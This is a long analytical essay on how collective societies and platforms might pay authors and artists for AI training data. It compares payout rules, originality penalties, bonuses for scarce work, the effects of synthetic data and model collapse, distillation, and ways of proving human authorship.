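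Deezer now deletes AI tracks that are linked to fraud or that nobody has played for six months. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that the company has kept more than 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations. Deezer relies on software that detects AI music. A collective management society dealing with text would find this harder, because detection is less reliable for text and many authors use AI for part of their work.

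### Underpaying original work

All these rules divide a pool of a given size. Dai and colleagues instead model how much creators would be paid, and so how much effort they would make, if they fully controlled their rights and could sell to an AI firm without legal or other transaction costs. In the model, this market fails because there is only one buyer, although defenders of strong copyright often expect such a market to work well.

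In the model, every question a user asks has a best answer, and each creator's work is an imperfect guess at it. Some errors are the creator's own, and effort reduces them. Others come from a trend or prejudice that many creators share. An original creator is one whom the shared trend hardly affects, and an imitator follows it closely. This definition suits a reporter who checks facts personally better than it suits a novelist, since there is no best answer for a novel to approximate.

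The firm offers creators a price per unit of work, and they produce until another unit would cost them more than the firm pays for it. Suppose a unit of original work is worth 1 to the firm, and making *h* units costs the creator *h*² ÷ 2. The best amount for society is 1 unit, because any more would cost more to make than it is worth. The firm would have to pay a price of 1 to get that much, and would keep nothing. At a price of 0.5, the creator supplies half a unit, and the firm pays 0.25 for work worth 0.5. This is the firm's most profitable price, so original creators produce half as much as would be best for society.

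The firm cuts imitators' effort by less. The first report of an event is very valuable and the twentieth adds almost nothing, so each imitator does little even under the ideal plan. If the firm cut their effort much further, it would lose part of the basic story. In a market with very many imitators and nobody else, effort is about 79% (1 ÷ ∛2) of the best level.

Dai and colleagues call the difference the *originality penalty*. The firm may well pay original creators more than imitators despite this penalty, but it would have to pay them far more than it does for them to do the best amount of work.

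The size of the penalty depends on there being a single buyer. Several developers bidding for the same scarce reporting would push its price up, as they may already do for specialist lawyers and doctors. The model also needs a way to measure effort. Dai and colleagues suggest code tests and scoring checklists, which exist for commissioned data but not for most published writing. The creators in the model earn nothing from readers, so they stop working entirely if the firm can take their output for free. The photographers in the Unsplash dataset cut their uploads by about 37%, a serious drop but far from a complete stop.

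The ranking of original work and imitation is more reliable than the exact figures, because it comes from the falling value of similar material. A royalty based on market prices would also penalise original work, since those prices already undervalue it the most.

### When a better model makes people's work more alike

Dai and colleagues then study the market over time. Training data goes out of date, so the firm must keep buying new data. Imitators use the firm's model to help them write, and rely on it more as it improves. Their work becomes more alike and so less useful for training the next model.

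In this version the firm pays everyone the same price, because it cannot easily tell which work is original when it buys in bulk. Once the model has learned the common patterns, further imitation is worth almost nothing. If there are nine imitators for every original creator, only about a tenth of the work the firm buys is useful, so it will pay at most about a tenth of what original work is worth. Original creators with better options leave, and the price does not rise to bring them back.

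The model's quality, *K*, is approximately:

K = S_O + S_C ÷ [1 + (σ² + λK) × S_C × β²]

S_O is the stock of original work and S_C the stock of imitation. β measures how closely imitators follow the shared trend, σ² is the ordinary uncertainty about that trend, and λ measures how much a better model increases the imitators' shared errors. If σ² and β are both 1 and there is no original work, an unlimited supply of imitation gives a quality of 1 when λ is 0, but quality never rises above 0.5 when λ is 2. In the second case, adding one unit of original work would raise quality to about 1.3.

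Dai and colleagues call this the *curse of precision*, because a good model reduces the supply of the work it needs to stay good. This can happen even if people write every new text, unlike the damage that can come from training a model on its own output.

This outcome is possible, but the paper does not estimate λ from data. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that original creators would not leave if the firm could pay them separately, as developers do when they commission experts or sign deals with particular newspapers. The firm in the model also considers only immediate profit, while one that planned several years ahead might pay to keep its best sources. The risk is greatest where one price covers everything, as with bulk licences for a platform's content or a flat fee per crawled page. Some evidence also points the other way. The Pixiv illustrators who faced the most competition from AI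 began to draw a wider range of characters.

### An intermediary that bargains for everyone

Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that sells all the creators' work together. It resembles a collective management society, but it is meant to solve the problem of a single buyer. Existing societies mainly make licensing cheaper, which would not solve that problem.

Raising the price alone would not work either. At a price of 1, the original creator from the earlier example does the right amount of work, but the firm makes no profit and leaves the market if the intermediary has any running costs. The intermediary therefore sets a price per unit high enough to encourage the best amount of effort, and uses a fixed sum to divide the gain between the two sides. Either side can pay the fixed sum. In this example, each creator pays 0.25, which the firm receives as a discount.

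| Per original creator | Firm buys directly | Intermediary, with equal bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| Units of effort | 0.5 | 1 |
| Firm pays | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Creator's cost | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Creator's gain | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Firm's gain | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The example ignores running costs and assumes that neither side has other offers. The creator's gain doubles and the firm loses nothing, because the additional work is worth more than it costs. If creators had more bargaining power than in this example, the firm would do better by buying from them directly. The intermediary would then need to bar members from selling on their own, which American competition law makes difficult. Dai and colleagues expect that this would require a statutory exemption.

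The intermediary divides the creators' gain by contribution, using the Aumann–Shapley value, which is related to the Shapley value. The calculation raises everyone's effort together from zero to its full level and credits each creator with the value their effort adds along the way. An imitator's credit shrinks as similar work accumulates, but an original creator's does not.

With all this in place, the model reaches the best possible outcome, and both sides are at least as well off as they would be outside the scheme. But this requires the intermediary to have full information about each creator's effort, cost, other offers and dependence on the shared trend. Dai and colleagues say this is unlikely in the real world and present the scheme as a benchmark.

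Each missing piece of information would cause a problem. A novelist could exaggerate a rival offer to get a bigger fixed payment. An imitator could claim to be original, and current attribution methods are far too inaccurate to check a single author's claim. The managers might also favour themselves, which the model doesn't account for. If members voted on the payout rule, imitators could easily outnumber original creators and reject it.

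The paper also leaves open whether creators would join voluntarily or the law would have to make them, and how to set prices if AI training becomes the main market for some kinds of work. Sales to readers give a rough idea of a novel's value, but there is no comparable measure for writing used only to train models.

### Paying for kinds of work in short supply

Chaimanowong designs a scheme for a picture-sharing platform that cannot tell human work from AI work. The platform pays the same bonus for every picture whose ordinary earnings pass a threshold, without asking how the picture was made.

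Suppose 100 people want pictures of dogs, half of them on beaches and half in snow, and 100 creators supply one picture each. Making a picture by hand takes work, while using an AI generator takes none but produces a beach picture nine times out of ten. If every creator uses the generator, there are 90 beach pictures and 10 snow pictures. In the model, the number of likes in each group is the square root of the product of its viewers and pictures, which gives 67 for the beaches and 22 for the snow. The total is 89, compared with 100 if the supply matched people's tastes.

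Each snow picture gets about 2.2 likes and each beach picture about 0.7, so high earnings per picture indicate that a kind of picture is scarce. If the bonus is paid only for kinds of picture that earn more than a threshold set between those two figures, it goes to snow pictures. Some creators then find it worthwhile to make snow pictures by hand, and they continue until the extra supply brings earnings down to the threshold. Spam gets no bonus if nobody looks at it.

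How much the platform should pay depends on how little the generator produces for part of the market. In Chaimanowong's two-group example, when 10% of the generator's output goes to the underserved half, the most profitable bonus is about 60% of the cost of making a picture by hand. At 20%, the most profitable choice is to pay no bonus and let everyone use AI.

In a simulation with 26,500 creators and a poorly trained generator, the bonus raised the platform's profit by about 3%. A lower threshold brought in more revenue but cost more in bonuses than it earned. Chaimanowong then ran the model for ten rounds, training each new generator on the previous round's pictures. Without a bonus, the pictures drifted towards a middle style that few viewers wanted. The best bonus kept the variety and raised total profit by about 8%.

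The scheme depends on creators being unable to steer the generator. In the model, a person who asks for a dog gets whatever the generator produces. Chaimanowong argues that more precise instructions also take effort, so low-effort AI work stays generic. But current image generators follow detailed instructions well, and typing "in snow" takes little effort. Creators would then earn the bonus by filling the gap with AI-generated snow pictures. Viewers would be better off, but the platform would have paid for very little human work.

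A threshold also makes fake viewers more valuable, because the view that takes a picture over it earns the whole bonus. The proof that a flat bonus is the platform's best scheme requires the platform to keep no more than about two thirds of the revenue, at the settings Chaimanowong uses. In the simulations the platform keeps 90%, so the simulated gains still hold within the model, but some other scheme might do better.

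VG Wort pays a fixed amount for each web text that gets at least about 1,500 visits a year, which is a simple version of the same idea. This encourages writers to produce many moderately popular texts, because a text with a million visits earns no more than one that just qualifies. VG Wort could move closer to Chaimanowong's scheme by lowering the threshold for subjects with few writers, such as a regional language.

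### Models that reach other conclusions

#### Payment that ends creators' sales

In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, a platform that has to pay for training data can let AI take a weaker creator's customers without losing her data. The effect grows as AI improves. A platform that doesn't pay for data keeps the price of creators' work unchanged so that they don't leave, while one that pays keeps raising that price until AI serves the whole market and the creators live on their data income.

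The payout rule affects which creators stay on the platform. Equal shares keep the weaker creator even if her work adds little to the AI. Shares weighted by contribution may not cover her costs, and she may leave. Equal shares are therefore better for keeping a wide range of contributors, while weighted shares are better for avoiding payments for data that adds little to the AI.

Dai and colleagues assume that creators choose how hard to work, so a better price brings better work, whereas this model fixes each creator's output. The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to. Dai and colleagues' model fits a photographer who can take more pictures next year, and this one fits a photographer with a finished catalogue.

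#### Subjects that date and subjects that don't

*How to Strategize Human Content Creation in the Era of GenAI?* (Esmaeili, Lim and colleagues, 2024) studies competition for readers and leaves out payment. In each round, a human team and an AI each publish on some topic, and the AI gets better at a topic as people write more about it.

If old work keeps its full training value, as with history or basic algebra, the AI catches up with human writers until writing no longer pays, and people stop. If work dates quickly, the AI can't build up an advantage. For example, if a story loses half its training value each round and people publish one story every round forever, the AI's stock never has more training value than one new story, because ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on adds up to 1. People still have a reason to return to writing, although their best strategy includes pausing while the AI's knowledge goes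 out of date.

On this view, news needs a royalty less than textbooks do. But in the model, AI competes with writers only by training on their work, whereas a chatbot can look up this morning's article without being trained on it. Esmaeili and colleagues suggest accounting for retrieval by treating stories as if they dated more slowly, which makes news more like history and strengthens the case for paying reporters when chatbots use their articles. In subjects that date slowly, human writers stop only once the AI is nearly as good, so losing them may do limited harm. The loss would be greater if the textbooks contained errors that nobody had a reason to correct.

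#### A market that never empties

Jiasun Li (2024) argues in *Is Generative AI an Existential Threat to Human Creatives?* that AI cannot replace human creators completely. Li borrows from Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz, who showed that share prices cannot reflect all information if information is costly, because if they did, nobody would pay to collect it. Likewise, if AI supplied everything readers wanted, nobody would pay to discover anything new, and the AI would have only stale information. Some human creators must therefore remain, much as some investors still research companies while others buy index funds.

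Li assumes that models only rework what people have already written. That is too strong for mathematics and programming, where AI now produces new results that a computer can check, but it is fair for reporting, where somebody has to attend the trial or call the council. Even for reporting, the argument shows only that some human creators will remain, and there could be very few of them.

### Effects on volume, quality and originality

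| Scheme | Volume | Quality | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat sum per person | Little change once people qualify | Creator's choice | Creator's choice |
| Payment per work | Large rise, mostly machine-made | Falls | Falls |
| Payment by audience | Rises in popular subjects | Rewards work that many people like | Weak reward for specialist work |
| Shapley value | Moderate rise, plus copies under other names | Rewards what improves the model | Rewards rare material, but also imitation of it |
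| Leave-one-out | Discourages duplicates | Rewards what improves the model | Strong reward until somebody imitates the work |
| Dai and colleagues' intermediary | Best level, with full information | Best level, with full information | Removes the penalty, with full information |
| Chaimanowong's bonus | Rises where supply is short | Rewards work that finds an audience | Fills gaps, possibly with AI work |

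Payment per work is the easiest rule to run, but it is the only one that clearly makes matters worse, because it rewards people for filling the pool with generated pages. A society that cannot measure contributions should pay each claimant a flat sum instead. This does little to encourage additional work, but it removes the reason to submit generated pages, and the society only has to confirm that each claimant is a real person who has published something.

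An audience threshold with a limit on the number of paid works per person would encourage more new work. The threshold excludes unread pages, and the limit caps what one person can gain from fake readers. This rule still undervalues work that few people read, and a formula is probably the wrong way to fund such work. An editor may recognise the value of a report on a town's water supply months before any reader or model has seen it. A society could set aside part of its income for editors to commission such work, as some of Europe's cultural funds already do with money from copying levies. The editors would make mistakes and have favourites, but nobody could collect the money by uploading the same archive twice.

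## How synthetic training data changes demand and payment

Models can now write much of the text that trains the next model, so a developer can improve its product while using fewer human documents. The effect on authors' income depends mostly on the royalty base.

### How much training data models now write

The largest developers keep their data mixes secret, so the best evidence comes from groups that publish theirs. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. Four trained on 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion (45%) of them generated by other models. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) covers a model from an American company whose data supplier generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens. If all of them went into the 20-trillion-token mix, at least 40% of it was synthetic. Most of this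 synthetic text rephrases existing web pages.

Europe's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must cover synthetic data, but it gives amounts only by type of content, such as text or video, and only in broad ranges. Readers therefore generally can't work out what share of the text came from a model. OpenAI's summary for its flagship model is dated 2 September 2026 (*Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra*). Other developers have published nothing. The AI Accountability Lab assessed 39 summaries and reported that 20 were still missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*).

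Synthetic data works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. The K2 team had two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, solve about 250 million mathematics problems, and had GPT-OSS write 259 million programming tasks. Training by trial and error also suits these subjects, because no person has to write or grade the answers.

However, the team left most of the synthetic pretraining text unchecked. It reasoned that a solution with one wrong step still contains thousands of useful tokens, and that strict checking would discard them all and make the data less varied.

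### Model collapse and the reply to it

The best-known risk of synthetic data is *model collapse*, a decline in quality that can occur when models train on the output of earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a new dataset, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth round, a passage about church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

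When models are trained on the output of earlier models, rare material disappears first. Suppose one document in 1,000 concerns a rare disease, and a model that has learned this proportion perfectly writes 1,000 new documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease, in which case a model trained only on them never learns about it. Real models also make mistakes, which later models copy and add to.

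Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that developers don't throw away their human data after each round. They add the new text to the old. In a simple statistical model, replacing all the data each time makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so it is ten times the original after ten. If each round's data joins everything before it, the error is at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100 ≈ 1.55

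times the original after ten rounds, and it never exceeds 1.64 times however many rounds follow. The human data keeps its influence even as its share shrinks.

*From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) shows that accumulating data prevents collapse but does not improve the model from one round to the next. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) finds that keeping a fixed share of real labels can still fail if the dataset does not grow, because random noise in a small sample can hide the information in the real labels.

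The most pessimistic result, described in the review *Context Collapse* (2026), is a proof that synthetic data amounting to only 0.1% of the total can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. That is hard to reconcile with K2-Horizon, which performs well with 45% synthetic data. The proof concerns the gain from adding ever more data of a given quality, whereas developers choose, filter and vary what they add. The review also notes that researchers use "model collapse" for several different failures.

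Filtering synthetic data reduces the loss from repeated training but does not prevent it. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) tested repeated training on medical data. When a quarter of the data was real, choosing the better synthetic examples preserved a vocabulary of 93 words, compared with 43 when the examples were mixed in at random. Even with this filtering, medical terms were only about 65% as common as in the original.

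Stricter checking of synthetic data does not always improve the model trained on it. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, study a simple model that generates answers and a perfect checker that keeps only those within a set distance of the truth. A tighter limit makes the remaining answers more accurate but leaves fewer of them. Where the model's errors are large, the remaining answers also tend to be on questions it already handled well, so it learns little from them. When training updates only part of the model, the error can fall at first and then rise as the limit tightens. When training updates the whole model, a tight enough limit can shrink the original error by a steady proportion each round.

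Outside mathematics and code, no perfect checker exists. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) argues that an imperfect checker moves the collapse elsewhere, because the model drifts towards whatever the checker accepts. If the checker gives higher scores to long, confident answers, later models will write them whether or not they are right.

Model collapse is therefore a poor basis for predicting that developers will have to come back and pay for human writing in general. Peukert relies on it when he doubts that synthetic data can replace new work. He also argues that models can only recombine what they have already seen, but this is truer of reporting than of mathematics.

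### What new human work still supplies

Rewriting existing text cannot teach a model about events that happened after the text was written. *It's All Training* (2026) explains that the French company PleIAs built a training set called SYNTH almost entirely by having models expand 58,698 Wikipedia articles. PleIAs still had to add documents on recent events and on AI research published after its copy of Wikipedia was made. Models trained on SYNTH also did markedly worse on tests of broad web knowledge, because the few source articles left out so much.

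Many languages still have little training text. The K2 team prepared about 750 billion tokens of French, but only 17 billion for Bengali, Urdu, Malayalam and Filipino together, although these languages have several hundred million speakers. Machine translation can add text, and the team used some for larger languages, but a translated American page about tenancy law does not cover the law in Kerala. Skills that people rarely write down, such as repairing an old loom, are poorly covered in every language.

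It is easy to notice when writing lacks taste, even though taste is harder to define. When GPT-OSS wrote programming tasks for the K2 team, 73% of them ended with "Good luck!" The team deleted the phrase and gave the model a random snippet of real code each time to keep the tasks varied. For other kinds of text, the model drew on documents from an index of nearly a billion web pages, so much of the variety in the synthetic data came from people. People are also still the best judges of whether a joke is funny or an essay is worth finishing.

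Human experts also supply the standard for checking machine-labelled data. For a model that sorts breast cancer patients for clinical trials, specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and the data company Snorkel AI wrote eight rules for classifying records. They tested the rules on 3,200 real records that experts had labelled by hand. Software then did most of the labelling, and the model reached 93% accuracy. The experts supplied a tiny share of the text, but it was needed to check the rest.

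### Scarce and dear, or cheap?

One forecast is that human data will become scarce and expensive. 姚 (2026), in *大模型竞争进入下半场* ("The race between large models enters its second half"), calls high-quality data a hard currency. The article, from China's *Science and Technology Daily*, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that developers will have nearly used up good public text between 2026 and 2032. It also reports that Snorkel AI's valuation tripled in a year to more than $3.5 billion. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) estimates that existing human text would cover only around 10% of the data the next generation of models could use. Access is also getting harder. Lorica (2026), in *Something changed in how AI gets fed*, describes a web on which owners attach more and more conditions to use.

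The opposite forecast is that synthetic substitutes will make human data cheap. SYNTH turned about 80 million tokens of source text into almost 80 billion. A small model trained on the result came within 0.7 points of a similar-sized Qwen model on open-ended tests and within 4.7 on multiple choice, with at most one-eightieth as much training text. An identical model trained on about 17 passes through the English Wikipedia itself scored 16 to 17 points lower on multiple choice, even after extra training in answering such questions.

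Human text can be scarce without becoming expensive. If it covers only a tenth of what developers want and models can write the rest, the price of an ordinary page depends on the cost of a machine-written substitute, which is very low. PleIAs built its SYNTH dataset by using models to expand 58,698 articles. That count understates the human work behind the dataset, because the models had already learned from enormous amounts of human text, but PleIAs did not have to pay for that text again.

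Both forecasts are probably right, but about different kinds of work. A model can write another explanation of photosynthesis, so the price of one should fall towards zero. It can't write the first account of a court hearing, but a developer who has that account can use a model to turn it into a hundred training texts. The first report therefore becomes more valuable, while another report of the same hearing is worth little. Developers already buy commissioned expert data on a large scale, which fits this pattern, as does Snorkel's growth. Snorkel sells datasets that combine a little expert judgement with a lot of automatic generation, so its valuation is not evidence that authors' archives are becoming more valuable.

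The total spent on human data could therefore rise while most authors earn less. Lorica gives an example from robotics, where developers have begun to train on video of people doing ordinary tasks. One team turned about 1,900 hours of this footage into more than 18,000 hours of training data, but anyone paid by the hour of footage would be paid only for the 1,900 hours.

### Where the royalty goes

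Suppose a developer earns 1,000 a year and trains a model on 100 human-written documents, paying 0.2 for each, or 20 in all. It then has the model write 80 new documents and uses them in place of 80 of the originals. If its revenue stays the same, the authors' income depends on how the royalty works.

| Royalty rule | Authors receive before | Authors receive after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 per human document in the training set | 20 | 4 |
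| 2% of revenue | 20 | 20 |
| 2% of revenue, reduced by the share of the developer's own data | 20 | 4 |
| A pool of 20 divided by attribution, with credit only for documents in the final set | 20 | 4 |
| A pool of 20 divided by attribution, with credit passed back through the model that wrote the text | 20 | 20 |

The third row resembles India's plan, if the officials who set the rate treat text from a developer's own models as proprietary. The last two rows assume that all 100 documents in the final set contribute equally and that the developer keeps any payment for its own documents.

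The fee per document also encourages the switch to synthetic text. If that text costs nothing to generate but makes the product slightly worse and reduces sales by 10, a developer paying the fee saves 16 and comes out 6 ahead. Under the revenue share, the developer loses 9.8 by switching, so it keeps the human documents.

A licence contract could avoid some of this loss by requiring payment for text derived from a work as well as for the work itself. Without such a term, a developer can pay for a document once, use it to train or prompt a model that rewrites it, and use the rewritten version in every later model for free. Copyright alone probably won't prevent this, because it does not protect the facts and methods that a good paraphrase keeps.

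### Passing credit through a model

For attribution to reach the original authors, it has to work in two stages. The first stage measures how much each synthetic document contributed to the final model, and the second measures how much each human document contributed to the synthetic one:

credit of human document *i* = direct credit + Σ (credit of synthetic document *s* × share of *s* owed to *i*)

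In the example, each document in the final set earns 0.2. The 80 synthetic documents earn 16 in total, which is split equally among all 100 original documents at 0.16 each. An author whose document is one of the 20 that stayed in the set gets both amounts, or 0.36, and an author whose document the developer replaced gets 0.16. Without this second stage, authors whose documents were replaced would get nothing, even though the model that generated the replacements was trained on their work.

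The arithmetic is simple, but current attribution methods are too inaccurate for paying individual authors even when there is only one stage, and the second stage adds its own errors. That stage also requires access to the model that wrote the synthetic text. The K2 team used models from Alibaba and OpenAI, and outsiders can download those models' finished parameters but not their training data.

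Keeping records during generation is a more promising approach. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) traces the behaviour of models that analyse tables back to particular synthetic training tasks, and from there to the known settings that produced each task. The paper tests the result by removing tasks and retraining. This works because a program created every task and its origin was recorded. Similar tracing could be possible for much of the text in SYNTH, since each expanded passage started from a known Wikipedia article.

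The K2 data shows how long such a chain can get. To produce about 3 trillion tokens of explanations, plans and arguments, the team started with questions that people had asked on Quora and a public set of search questions. A model wrote five follow-ups to each, which gave roughly 6 million questions. The software retrieved eight web documents for each question, and GPT-OSS used them to write an average of nearly 190 texts. A developer could log the eight documents and pay their owners, but the log would omit everyone whose writing GPT-OSS was trained on, and probably the Quora users as well.

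### Distillation from another company's model

*Distillation* means training one model on the output of another, and it can leave human authors out of the payment calculation altogether. Suppose company A trains on the 100 human documents and pays 2% of its revenue in royalties. Company B buys answers worth 50 from A's model, trains on nothing else, and earns 500. The sale to B raises A's royalty payment by 1. If the law also charges B at the same rate, authors receive another 10. If it charges only companies that trained on copyrighted works, B can argue that it copied none and owes nothing.

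Authors get even less if A gives its model away, because then B pays nothing for the answers. The K2 team got most of its synthetic text from free models, and released its own models for free too. A levy on sellers of AI products, such as the one Senftleben proposes, would still collect money from companies that build on free models.

Model owners can restrict what others do with their models' output, but the writers whose work trained those models mostly cannot. The K2 team removed text written by Meta's Llama models from the public datasets it used. It does not say why, but Llama's licence sets conditions on models trained on its output, and the licences for Qwen3 and GPT-OSS are much more permissive. A publisher could seek a similar term in its own contracts, requiring anyone who trains on the output of a model licensed to use its work to pay as well. The term would bind only companies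 that sign it or buy from someone who has.

Enforcement would depend on proving that distillation took place. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares recurring sentence patterns in a model's output with those of candidate source models. The method needs only the models' output text, and it still identified the source after developers had trained the distilled model further. A regulator could use such evidence to presume that a model owes the same royalties as its source. But the method doesn't measure how much of the model's value came from the source, so it is better suited to deciding whether royalties are owed than to dividing them precisely.

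### What a revenue share pays for

A revenue share still pays authors when a developer turns to synthetic data because the payment no longer depends on how much human work it uses. For the same reason, it does little to encourage new work. In the example, authors keep receiving 20 a year even if none of them writes another word. If the society divides the money equally among all registered works, an author who adds one work to the existing 100 earns just under 0.2 from it, whether it reports something new or repeats old news.

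The payout rule has to restore the incentive to make new work. Suppose 10 of the 100 works appeared in the last two years, and the society reserves half the money for recent works and shares the rest equally among all 100. Each recent work then earns 1 from the reserved half and 0.1 from the other half, while an older work earns only 0.1. One more new work would earn about 1, roughly five times as much as under equal division. The older authors would lose half their income, and those who see the royalty as payment for past use would reasonably resent that.

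Favouring recent work also makes cheating more profitable. If someone registers 90 machine-made works as new alongside 10 genuine ones, the payment per work from the reserved half of the fund falls from 1 to 0.1, and the cheat collects 90% of that half. Requiring a minimum audience would stop some of these registrations, but it would also exclude the obscure reports and works in small languages that models most lack. To pay for recent human work, a fund therefore needs some way to tell whether a person or a machine made each work.

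### Proving that a person made it

Software meant to detect AI-generated work is a weak basis for withholding payment. Chaimanowong reports that existing detectors often fail on output from generators they were not designed for, and that resizing or rotating a picture can defeat them. Even a much better detector that wrongly flagged only 2% of human works would reject 20,000 honest claims in a million, and those creators would have to prove that they had made their own work.

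Some AI companies label their output instead. OpenAI uses Content Credentials, which attach information about a file's origin, adds SynthID watermarks to images and audio, and provides public tools for checking them. Such labels help platforms find AI pictures that nobody has tried to disguise. Chaimanowong points out that editing a file or taking a screenshot can remove some of them. Labels also identify only the output of companies that use them, so an unlabelled picture may have come from a person or from an open model run on a laptop.

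A payment fund needs positive evidence that a person made the work. Some cameras can sign a photograph when they take it, although a person can still use one to photograph a generated image on a screen. Writers can keep drafts, notes and recordings of interviews. The Authors Guild certifies human-written books, but it relies largely on the author's word. For older work, the date is good evidence in itself, because hardly anyone could have generated a convincing article before 2020. This makes old archives more valuable to developers that want text without machine-made pages, but it doesn't help people writing today prove that their work is human.

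Random audits would cost less than checking every claim. If a society pays £20 per work and audits one claim in 50, cheating stops being worthwhile once the penalty for a false claim passes about £980. That penalty would be severe for an honest hobbyist who has thrown away the drafts, so the society might penalise only people who claim for dozens of works and can't produce evidence for any of them. Commissioning work avoids much of the problem, because an editor can ask to see the notes along the way.

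The right evidence also depends on what the money is for. If the aim is to support people who write for a living, the society has to establish that a person did the work. If the aim is to give future models information they lack, it mainly has to establish that someone found something out. A reporter who sits through a council meeting and has a chatbot tidy up the article has supplied new facts, but a person who rewrites an encyclopedia entry by hand has not. A fund for new facts could check whether the meeting took place and whether the reporter attended, which is easier than deciding who chose the words. That test doesn't work for poetry or for a language that few people write, because there the words themselves are the contribution.
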